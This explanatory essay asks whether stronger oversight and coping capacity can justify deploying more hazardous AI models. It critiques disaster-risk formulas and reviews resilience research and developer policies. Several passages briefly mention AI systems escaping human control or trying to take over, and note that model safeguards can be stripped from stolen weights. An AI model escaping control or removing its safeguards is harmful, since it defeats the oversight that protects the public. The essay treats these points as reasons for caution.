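# Can stronger oversight justify riskier AI systems? What disaster vulnerability research implies

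## What does it mean for oversight capacity to offset AI hazard?

According to the offset claim, a developer or regulator may approve a more hazardous AI system because the institutions around it have grown stronger. A company might justify releasing a model that is better at breaking into computers by citing its improved monitoring, the government's new pre-release testing, and faster repair of flawed software at hospitals and banks. The claim takes its form from disaster research. Agencies that plan for floods and earthquakes have sometimes written risk as hazard times vulnerability divided by capacity, a formula in which greater capacity allows for greater hazard at the same level of risk.

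Regulators already face similar decisions. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order cut off access for foreign nationals, and the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

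Those promises strengthen oversight. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models also came back with extra security limitations, which make the models themselves less hazardous. So the episode is a mixed case. In a pure case of offsetting, the model would be at least as dangerous as before, and any added safety would come from its surroundings.

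### Five terms

Everyday speech runs several of these ideas together, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Term | Meaning | Flood example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | A river that can burst its banks | A model that can find and exploit flaws in software |
| Exposure | The people, property and systems that a hazard can reach | Houses and roads on the floodplain | Hospitals and banks whose computers an attacker using the model can reach |
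| Vulnerability | The conditions that make harm to those exposed more likely | Weak walls, families without savings | Old software with known flaws, services with no offline fallback |
| Coping capacity | The resources and systems that absorb a shock, respond to it and recover from it soon after it strikes | Rescue boats, shelters, pumps | Incident response teams, clean backups, quick repair of software |
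| Oversight capacity | The ability of developers, auditors, regulators and emergency bodies to detect, stop, contain and repair harm from AI systems | By analogy: river gauges, dam inspectors, an authority that can order an evacuation | Monitoring for misuse, outside audits, a regulator that can order a model offline |

The UN's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include AI. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), a hazard may be a natural process or a human activity. Anthropic described Fable 5 in similar terms at its release, warning that without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

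People most often confuse exposure with vulnerability. *Determinants of Risk* (Cardona, van Aalst et al., 2012), a chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, separates them with the example of someone who lives on a floodplain but has the means to adapt the building and their own behaviour. That person is exposed but not vulnerable. Nobody can be vulnerable to a flood without being exposed to it, because a flood does no direct damage to a house it doesn't reach. A bank that does all its business online but repairs its software within hours is in roughly the same position as the person on the floodplain.

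AI governance research already uses the definition of coping capacity. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole countries and suggests measures such as incident response and the uptake of software patches. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends it to companies.

Coping capacity, in the sense used here, applies only once the shock occurs. Oversight capacity also covers the period before that, when an auditor finds a dangerous ability in a model or a developer closes an attacker's account. If an auditor's finding leads the developer to remove the ability, the formula already records the improvement as a lower hazard, so also crediting the audit as capacity would count it twice.

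### Where the formula comes from

Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner published the older and simpler formula in 1994, in the first edition of their book *At Risk*:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability

Richard Olson, a former director of a disaster research institute at Florida International University, treats the equation as the foundation of much later disaster research in the university's *Revisiting the Foundational "Disaster" Risk Equation*. Cardona and colleagues recount that before the 1990s, most studies of risk looked mainly at the hazard, such as how strong an earthquake was or how high a river rose. The four scholars multiplied hazard by vulnerability to show that social conditions are just as much a cause of risk, because if vulnerability is zero, risk is zero no matter how violent the storm is.

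*Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, second edition) calls the formula a "pseudo-equation", a convenient way to show how its parts relate. It argues that researchers should give the ways society produces vulnerability at least as much attention as natural hazards. Its example is a landslide after heavy rain, which can sweep away houses in Topanga Canyon, a wealthy part of greater Los Angeles, or in the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro or Caracas. The Californian homeowner chose the slope for the view, can pay for engineering that makes a slide less likely, and usually has insurance, credit and somewhere else to go. The slum dweller lives on the slope because it is the affordable housing closest to work, and may lose home, tools and savings at once.

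They also argue from trends. When they wrote, researchers broadly agreed that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, yet the number of disasters had climbed. Better reporting might explain some of the rise, but they thought it was too steep for that alone, so they also looked to population growth, urbanisation, debt, war and other pressures on society. They used the formula to show governments and researchers where else to look for the causes of a disaster, not to work out how much extra flooding a well-run town could safely accept.

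Capacity came into the formula later, and partly as a corrective. Some researchers thought that the emphasis on vulnerability made people in poor countries look like helpless victims, Cardona and colleagues note, and wanted to recognise their strengths as well. In July 2002 the secretariat of the International Strategy for Disaster Reduction, a United Nations programme known as UN/ISDR, released a preliminary version of a global review of disaster work, UN/ISDR's *Living with Risk* (2002). Its second chapter, *Risk awareness and assessment*, prints a "risk equation" with a divisor:

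Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability / Capacity

A looser alternative appears just below it, in which risk is some function of hazard and of vulnerability divided by capacity. In this version capacity acts only on vulnerability, and doubling the capacity might not make up for doubling the hazard, because risk could depend more heavily on hazard. This fits how disaster specialists were using the word "capacity". In Cardona and colleagues' account, it meant the good features of a community that might offset its vulnerability, and they do not mention it offsetting the hazard.

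The formula that divides by capacity belongs to the preliminary 2002 version of UN/ISDR's review. UN/ISDR revised the review in response to readers' comments and critiques and reissued it as *Living with Risk* (2004), launched on 14 July of that year according to a United Nations press release. In the revised chapter, *Risk awareness and assessment*, the "risk equation" has become a "risk notation", which is hazard times vulnerability again. The chapter still discusses people's capacities but no longer divides by them. By 2016, the official definition of disaster risk contained no arithmetic. The UN General Assembly report defines risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, without specifying what kind of function.

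### The trade in numbers

Read as ordinary arithmetic, the 2002 formula allows greater capacity to offset greater hazard. Suppose an AI system scores 4 for hazard, and the society around it scores 3 for vulnerability and 2 for capacity.

4 × 3 / 2 = 6

Now a developer proposes a system that is twice as hazardous, and over the same period the society has doubled its capacity.

8 × 3 / 4 = 6

If vulnerability is constant, risk stays the same as long as hazard and capacity grow in the same proportion, so a regulator who accepted the earlier system would seem to have no reason to refuse the later one.

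The result in the second line depends heavily on the capacity score of 4. The scores have no units, and it is not obvious what would make one country's capacity exactly twice another's. Because capacity is the divisor, overestimating it can greatly understate the risk. If the new capacity is mostly nominal and the true figure is still 2, the risk is 12. If the new system overwhelms the responders and leaves them with an effective capacity of 1, the risk is 24.

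### How the formula entered AI safety

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) brought the formula into AI safety. The paper is a guide for researchers who want to analyse existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently cut short humanity's long-term potential. It begins with risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability and illustrates this with leaks from a chemical plant. The owner can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building far from towns, or lower the workers' vulnerability by giving them protective clothing. The paper calls the equation "notional" and explains that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction, which is a reason to be wary of putting numbers into it.

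They then extend the equation by dividing by "ability to cope", to allow for how well people can handle accidents or recover from them. They write that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. Division by zero is undefined, but the risk grows without limit as the ability to cope approaches zero. With hazard at 8 and vulnerability at 3, an ability to cope of 0.1 gives a risk of 240, and 0.01 gives 2,400. Existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, which rules out recovery, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of such events is limitless under the equation.

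The paper that brought the divisor into AI safety used it to argue for caution. It accepts that in many settings the risk remaining above a certain level of reliability is acceptable, but it makes an exception for existential risks because even one failure would be too many. By that reasoning, an offset might be open to discussion for a model that could help criminals break into company networks, but not for a system that might permanently escape human control.

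Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme raises another difficulty for counting oversight as capacity. It sorts safety research by the part of the equation it acts on. Work on robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Work on alignment, which tries to keep AI systems from having harmful goals or habits, reduces the hazard. Monitoring, which includes detecting malicious use and hidden abilities, reduces exposure. Much of what developers and regulators now call oversight is monitoring in this sense, so the scheme places it in the numerator with exposure, rather than in the denominator with the ability to cope. This is only a bookkeeping choice, but a regulator who counts the same monitoring team in both places will underestimate the risk.

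### Three claims about capacity

Much of the appeal of the offset claim comes from its resemblance to two more modest claims.

One of these is that capacity lowers risk. The same flood kills fewer people in a town with boats, shelters and practised evacuation plans than in a town without them. In the UN General Assembly report's terminology, coping capacities contribute to the reduction of disaster risks. This causal claim holds the hazard fixed, and researchers can test it against the record of past disasters.

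The claim that oversight capacity offsets AI hazard could also mean that capacity should guide the choice of safeguards, with developers adding protection where defences are weak. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest that low cyber resilience in a country might inform the threshold at which a model refuses requests. A person can agree with this and still hold that no country's oversight capacity makes a more dangerous model acceptable.

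The offset claim is that capacity permits more hazard, and it requires premises that the other two claims don't. In the example above, if the society doubles its capacity and the developer keeps the original system, the risk falls by half, from 6 to 4 × 3 / 4 = 3. Deploying the system with a hazard of 8 would bring the risk back to 6, in exchange for whatever good the stronger system does. That might be a sensible trade, but it rests on the assumptions that 6 was an acceptable level of risk, that people should be indifferent between two systems with the same score, and that the developer or regulator has the standing to make it on everyone's behalf. No formula can supply those assumptions. The UN experts treat acceptable risk as dependent on a society's economic, political, cultural and other conditions.

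The hazards in disaster work are usually natural. Cardona and colleagues point out that disaster managers concentrate on exposure and vulnerability because policy can often influence these, in contrast to the hazard. An AI developer, however, chooses how hazardous a system to release. That choice falls under what the UN General Assembly report calls prospective risk management, which seeks to avoid creating new risks. Preparedness, response and recovery fall under compensatory risk management, which deals with the residual risk that other measures cannot effectively reduce. Arguing that oversight capacity offsets AI hazard means using compensatory measures to justify creating a new risk.

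That does not refute it, since towns do license chemical plants partly based on how capable their fire brigades are. But a brigade's record with house fires is weak evidence that it can handle a chemical fire, and a record of coping with today's AI systems is likewise weak evidence of being able to cope with a system twice as hazardous.

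## What is the case for letting capacity justify riskier AI systems?

The best case for the offset claim starts from the fact that a model's harm depends on where people use it as well as on what it can do. A model that writes working attack code does less damage where IT staff repair their software within hours than where they take months. A developer who looks only at the model will hold back some systems that a well-defended society could tolerate. A model that can write attack code might also find the flaws before an attacker does. If responders can reliably catch and repair the extra harm, refusing the more capable system gives up such benefits for very little safety.

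Most of the researchers whose work supports this argument were arguing only that society should prepare. Some of their reasons favour riskier releases much more strongly than others do.

### Scoring a country's defences

Gandhi and colleagues come closest to making the offset claim. They think developers' risk assessments rely too narrowly on testing the model, and their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (September 2025) is meant to add the missing context. It sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. A country's heavy reliance on digital services, for example, counts towards its vulnerability, and its supply of cybersecurity professionals counts towards its coping capacity. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including training, security standards for critical infrastructure and the use of AI in defence.

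The prototype applies these groups to two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that if a country is "meaningfully resilient to cyber risks", an AI system with some offensive cyber ability may deserve lower priority as a risk there. This is a mild form of offsetting, because an analyst can rank a threat lower without approving anything. But Gandhi and colleagues also want the framework to help guide risk thresholds and deployment decisions, which could easily lead to letting a more resilient country have a riskier model. Developers often release a model in many countries at once, so an attacker in a resilient country can use it against a hospital in a fragile one.

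They tried the framework on Australia, using public data, and the cyber results were mixed. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the country in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Cyberattacks had hit 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees, compared with an average of 19.53% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

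Gandhi and colleagues did not try to combine such figures into a single score. Their main difficulty was that they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable results for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough. They could still list things to improve, such as medical stockpiles and the government's own security. A minister who wants to build capacity can use that list, but a developer could not use it to work out how much extra hazard Australia could absorb, even if such indicators predicted what happens in a real shock.

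They describe the framework as a preliminary input to risk assessment and their choice of indicators as only indicative. They considered a category for AI systems that escape human control, but left it out because the definitions it would need "remain underdeveloped". So the framework does not cover the systems for which Hendrycks and Mazeika thought the ability to cope might be zero.

### Dangerous abilities get cheaper

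Preparation matters more if restriction cannot keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that restriction will fail in this way because training costs keep falling. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every system above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually individuals.

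Safeguards on the models don't solve this. Some developers release models without them, and a small team that has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply remove the safeguards. Thieves can also steal the weights of a well-guarded model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner compares controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the gap between the best AI models and publicly available abilities is a few months at most.

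Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt at three points. Their example is an attacker who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff to spot the emails. And it can limit the damage from a break-in by planting false documents among the real ones.

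This is a strong argument for building capacity. It can also support releasing a more hazardous model, but not because capacity offsets the hazard. If rivals will soon offer the same ability, one more release adds little harm, even in a country with no defences. The argument does not justify a release by the developer of the most capable model, who would be the first to introduce the ability. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while holding fixed which abilities exist and how they spread, which leaves open whether to accept a greater hazard.

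### Time to build defences

If restriction only delays the spread of dangerous abilities, much depends on what people do during the delay. Toner calls the period between the first clear sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help power and water companies rework their security. They can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or delaying their spread. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

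Toner opposes trying to restrict such models indefinitely, but she favours short delays. When a regulator is deciding whether to allow a release, this is close to the opposite of the offset claim, because the delay holds back the hazard while capacity catches up. A regulator could still turn this into an offset by requiring the defences first and allowing wider release afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for much the same reason. The regulator would then need to check that somebody had built the defences, because a delay alone doesn't train responders or patch hospital computers.

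Toner acknowledges that this could fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She is not optimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that the intervals between threats are already short. It treats the coming months' work on the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos as preparation for the next generation of threats, expected in the "coming months and years". Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that try to take over, because nobody has experience with such a problem.

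### Harms nobody predicted

Both arguments depend on someone being able to identify the threat in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a case for resilience that doesn't. They doubt that anyone can pin down AI's risks well before deployment, so they want policymakers to focus on the ability to limit damage from whatever happens. General preparations can help with disruptions that have quite different causes. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police in July 2024, they needed a way to work without the affected computers, as they would have in an attack.

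Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three are "no regret" policies, which they expect to help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building up research and technical expertise in government, and taking practical steps such as setting up early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. None of these measures requires accepting a more dangerous model.

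The fourth group includes open releases of models and making AI widely available for defence. Here they argue for deploying more hazard as well as building capacity, because they count wide access to powerful AI as part of resilience. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course.

How much this supports the offset claim depends partly on whether the wider releases really do strengthen defenders. It also depends on how predictable the harms are, because nobody can say that capacity offsets a hazard without knowing roughly how large the hazard is. If nobody foresaw a harm, nobody can have checked that the response would be big enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to settle AI policy by multiplying probabilities by harms, because they think the probabilities have no sound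 basis. Their objection applies equally to a regulator who claims to have balanced hazard against capacity. Bernardi and colleagues add that some harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly, and a general ability to recover does little against those.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be less troubled by this, because they regard catastrophe from an AI with its own goals as speculative and expect ordinary defences to protect against it too. Toner is less sure, and I don't see how improving a country's incident response could reconcile the two views.

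### The price of holding back

Strong defences give a regulator a reason to accept more hazard only if caution means giving up some benefit. Bernardi and colleagues describe a trade-off between use and misuse. Removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a terrorist, but it may also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease. They think a society that adapts well could enjoy the benefits of such abilities without unacceptable risk, which is very nearly the offset claim.

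In cybersecurity, restricting what AI models can do may even weaken the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a Google agent called Big Sleep, which searches for unknown flaws and in 2025 reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one.

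Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on the history of software. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding certain flaws. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

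This argument supports deployment more directly than the other three, because it gives a reason to want the more hazardous system. But it doesn't always support a general release. A developer can get some of the defensive benefit at a lower hazard by giving a model to the people who maintain important software before offering it to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. So by their own account, much of the capacity that an offset would rely on does not exist yet.

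### Resilience in current policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, has a section on resilience. It divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For example, a hospital might resist a cyberattack with stronger logins, absorb it by isolating infected machines, and recover from it using offline backups. Governments might then adapt by requiring organisations to report incidents.

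The report presents all this as a complement to safeguards on the models, part of a "defence-in-depth" that avoids relying too heavily on any one measure. This is hard to reconcile with offsetting. A second layer is meant to work when the first fails, so a developer who relaxes the first because the second has improved gives up some of that protection.

It also finds little evidence on how well these measures work against AI risks, and little funding for them. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and the backers of OpenAI's Stargate project have pledged $500 billion over four years for infrastructure.

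Developers acknowledge that harm depends on context, and Gandhi and colleagues cite Microsoft and Google DeepMind as examples. Treating a society's capacity to cope with harm as a reason to release a system would go further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has no test for this. Anthropic commits to publishing regular risk reports that assess the risk left after its own mitigations and explain whether the benefits justify it. The required contents do not include whether hospitals or governments could cope with the harm, although a report could cover this under the heading for other relevant factors.

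Anthropic may argue that its own systems add little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. It could therefore call the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still go ahead. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, a decision that rests partly on this reasoning needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This reasoning is the argument from diffusion, and it doesn't require anyone's defences to improve.

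Anthropic does plan to add to outside capacity in one area. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, it promises to send policymakers recommendations on early detection and response. It does not claim credit for what governments do with the recommendations.

### Who has to do the coping?

One objection to building riskier AI and expecting society to cope is that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people downstream, who must then "adjust". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, by Catherine Simons and colleagues, makes this objection and notes that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in publicity for their philanthropy and in arguments against regulation. Developers also bear only some of the cost of the harm their systems might do and have limited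 incentives to pay for society's defences, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Adaptation need not place the whole burden on the people at risk. Bernardi and colleagues use road deaths in Britain as an example of a society adapting to a dangerous technology, and they credit both more careful pedestrians and speed limits, which restrict drivers.

Simons and colleagues reply to the complaint by reversing the assessment framework to measure how a company's deployment decisions affect a society's condition. Gandhi and colleagues had measured that condition so that companies could take it into account. Simons and colleagues use 16 indicators and concentrate on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Some indicators cover vulnerability, such as how far the company's agents have spread into important work and how much they can do without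 approval. Others cover whether someone can halt an agent quickly, whether the company repairs or compensates for harm, and whether it discloses incidents.

They tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was good where resilience matched the company's products, such as logging what agents do and controlling their identities. It was weaker where a commitment might disadvantage the company. The documents described tools that block risky actions but contained no commitment to an emergency shutdown. "Remediation" generally meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating someone an agent had harmed. Microsoft's guidance left much of the responsibility for safe use with customers. Its policy called for further review and mitigation of models in its highest risk tier, which includes systems that could fully automate AI research, but did not prohibit deploying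 them.

Simons and colleagues looked only at public documents, so Microsoft may do more than they found, and one company cannot represent the industry. Still, their one case supports the complaint more than it rebuts it. They also add a way to hold a company to account when it cites society's defences, since its own products may be weakening those defences. In the earlier example, hazard and capacity both doubled while vulnerability stayed at 3, which kept the risk at 6. If hospitals and banks come to depend on the new system and vulnerability rises to 4, the risk becomes 8 × 4 / 4 = 8, even though the country has doubled its capacity.

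## Can the risk formula support trading capacity against hazard?

All these calculations make sense only if multiplying and dividing the scores produces a meaningful number. If it doesn't, doubling a country's capacity score doesn't justify any particular increase in hazard. Disaster researchers and risk analysts have given several reasons to doubt that the result is meaningful, and most of them would apply even if every assessor were honest and careful.

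### Scores without units

Dividing kilometres by hours gives a speed because both quantities have units and a true zero. A hazard score of 8 out of 10 has neither, so it shows only that the assessors think this system is more dangerous than one that scored 4, not that it could do twice as much harm.

The choice of scale can therefore decide the answer. In the original example, 4 × 3 / 2 and 8 × 3 / 4 both came to 6. Suppose the same assessors had used a scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10. Every score drops by one, and the two risks become:

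3 × 2 / 1 = 6

7 × 2 / 3 = 4.7

The more hazardous system now looks safer, although nobody's judgments have changed. Or, if each extra point of hazard represents a doubling of the potential harm, going from 4 to 8 multiplies the harm by sixteen, and doubling the capacity offsets very little of that.

The US Department of Homeland Security ran into this problem when it scored the protection of important sites. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), one scoring system gave a high metal fence with barbed wire 71 points and a six-foot wooden fence 13. None of the department's staff could say whether the ratio of 71 to 13 meant anything. In another example, using illustrative data for downtown Chicago, security improvements raised a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the presenters called "a 31.06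 percent decrease in vulnerability". The review committee could not tell whether the 31% referred to expected yearly loss, expected casualties or only a position on the scale. If each index value could be off by 20%, even their order might be wrong.

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can produce good risk models. The committee judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which use this formula, to be near the state of the art. In a flood model, the threat is the yearly chance of a given river flow, the vulnerability is the probability that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the loss in money or lives. But these figures rest on physics and long records, and analysts can compare the predictions with what happened. Even then, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 is not unusual.

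An AI regulator could try to imitate this by replacing the capacity score with the uncontained share, the fraction of potential harm that responders fail to prevent. Suppose a system could do $100 million of harm and responders would prevent 60% of it. The uncontained share is 0.4, and the loss is $40 million. If a new system could do $200 million of harm, responders would have to prevent 80% of it to keep the loss the same. At $400 million, they would have to prevent 90%.

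The formula allows greater capacity to offset greater hazard, but this is demanding. If a response already stops 90% of the harm and the hazard doubles again, the response must halve the share that gets through, from 10% to 5%, to keep total harm from rising. Doubling the staff or the budget may not achieve that, for example if every case has to wait for the same few experts.

### Counting one improvement twice

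The formula puts vulnerability in the numerator and capacity in the denominator, which treats them as separate. Researchers disagree about the boundary between them. The National Research Council treats coping capability as part of vulnerability, along with exposure and longer-term adaptation. *Reducing People's Vulnerability to Natural Hazards* (Cannon, 2008) divides vulnerability into five parts, including governance and the social protection people need when they can't or won't protect themselves. On either definition, a competent emergency authority already makes people less vulnerable, so also crediting it as capacity would count it twice.

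The error can be large. Suppose vulnerability is 3, capacity is 2 and the highest acceptable risk is 6. The government then pays for hospitals to keep working when their computers fail. One assessor records this as a fall in vulnerability from 3 to 2, and can now accept a hazard of 6:

6 × 2 / 2 = 6

A second assessor records the same fall in vulnerability but also raises capacity from 2 to 3, and can accept a hazard of 9:

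9 × 2 / 3 = 6

The hospitals are the same in both cases. The extra three points of hazard come entirely from the bookkeeping.

Dropping one of the two terms as the opposite of the other would not solve the problem. Davis, Haghebaert and Peppiatt (2004), in *“Social Vulnerability and Capacity Analysis” Workshop*, argue that capacity and vulnerability "cannot always be considered as two ends of a spectrum". A person can have a lot of both, or little of either. Old people, for instance, often appear on lists of vulnerable groups, but they may also remember earlier disasters, know how people coped with them and have a wide circle of family and friends.

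Davis and colleagues propose a cleaner division, in which "capacity" covers all of a community's resources and abilities, and "vulnerability" covers only the factors that help put people at risk. This helps, but some cases remain ambiguous. If a bank has no offline backup, an assessor could reasonably record that as either a vulnerability or a missing capacity.

The INFORM Risk Index, a joint project of the European Commission and humanitarian organisations, counts the weaknesses of individuals and households as vulnerability and those of institutions and infrastructure as lack of coping capacity. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, found that the two are still correlated across the index's 191 countries (0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One component, socio-economic vulnerability, fitted the coping capacity dimension (0.90)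 better than its own vulnerability dimension (0.81).

That doesn't prove that the two dimensions measure the same thing, because poor countries may have both fragile households and weak institutions. The auditors were not very concerned about it. They generally want the parts of an index to be correlated, so that a single score can summarise them. But somebody who wants to trade one part off against another needs to know that an improvement in one isn't already included in the other.

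### Whose capacities?

In disaster research, "capacities" first meant the strengths of the people at risk. Cannon gives the best-known evidence of those strengths, which is that local people do the largest share of emergency response and rescue in most disasters.

Rampengan, Boedhihartono and colleagues (2014), in *Capacities in Facing Natural Hazards*, studied a village on Ruang, a small Indonesian island that has had volcanic eruptions and earthquakes. They concluded that the villagers' capacities and social cohesion could offset the link between marginalisation and vulnerability. The villagers were offsetting their own disadvantage, and nobody was proposing to increase the hazard they faced.

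The word "capacity" once described what villagers could do for themselves, but its meaning later widened. The UN chapter *Risk awareness and assessment* refers to "individual, institutional and societal capacities". In INFORM, coping capacity means the organised activities of a country and its government, together with its infrastructure.

A word's meaning can legitimately change, so this history doesn't refute the offset claim. But it limits what evidence from disaster research can support the claim. Neighbours digging each other out of collapsed houses is very little evidence of whether a national AI office could stop a dangerous model.

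Who relies on whose capacity also matters. Nurses who can work from paper records after a cyberattack have a capacity in the original sense, but a developer who counts on it has probably not consulted them. Davis and colleagues consider it essential that vulnerable groups take part in any assessment of capacities. They also stress that vulnerability is local and that assessments become less accurate as the area they cover grows, which is a problem for giving a whole country one score.

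### When the hazard and the response go wrong together

Suppose a regulator has found sensible units and avoided double-counting. Let H be the harm a system could do and L the share of that harm that isn't contained, so the harm that gets through is H × L. Both H and L are uncertain in advance. Multiplying their averages gives the average harm that gets through only if H and L are uncorrelated.

Write E[X] for the average of X over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The covariance of H and L measures how far they tend to be above or below their averages at the same time:

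Cov(H, L) = E[(H − E[H]) × (L − E[L])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

Cov(H, L) = E[HL] − E[H]E[L] − E[H]E[L] + E[H]E[L] = E[HL] − E[H]E[L]

Rearranging this gives the expected harm:

E[HL] = E[H]E[L] + Cov(H, L)

Multiplying the two averages leaves out the last term, the covariance. If the response tends to be worst when the hazard is greatest, the covariance is positive and expected harm is higher than the product of the averages.

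This can change which of two systems looks safer. System A's hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and its uncontained share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. System B always has a hazard of 5 and an uncontained share of 0.4.

| | Average hazard | Average uncontained share | Product of averages | Expected harm if A's bad values coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
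| System B | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A is safer if we compare the products of averages. But if A's high hazard always comes with its high uncontained share, the harm is either 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 or 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which averages 2.3. This exceeds the product of A's averages, 1.5, by the covariance, 0.8.

A weak correlation would not reverse the ranking, because A becomes the more harmful system only if its hazard and uncontained share are both high or both low more than about 81% of the time. A negative correlation would reduce A's expected harm. If the developer assigns its best monitoring to its most dangerous model, so that A always gets the better response when its hazard is high, the expected harm is only 0.7.

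There are reasons to expect the unfavourable kind with AI. A model that is better at breaking into computers may also help an intruder delete the logs that responders need. If testers miss a dangerous ability, the hazard is greater than anyone thought and nobody has prepared for it. Whole sets of defences have also failed together in real disasters, and AI safeguards could too.

National data also give some support. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek report a correlation of 0.48 between hazard and lack of coping capacity, so countries facing greater hazards tend to be less able to cope. The correlation comes mostly from human hazards, chiefly armed conflict (0.53), and much less from natural hazards (0.15). These figures compare countries, not the possible outcomes of releasing one system, so a regulator can't use them to estimate the covariance for an AI model, but they do show that assuming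 it to be zero would be unwise.

When capacity is uncertain, using its average in the formula understates the average risk, even without any correlation. Suppose hazard is 8, vulnerability is 3, and capacity is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Dividing by the average capacity of 4 gives a risk of 6. But the risk is either 12 or 4, which averages 8.

### The same dispute over terrorism

Risk analysts have already argued about a similar formula. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies began to set priorities for protecting infrastructure with:

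Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In this formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations among its terms. He also argues that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that people cannot simply add up the calculated risks or use the scores to find the best way to spend a defence budget.

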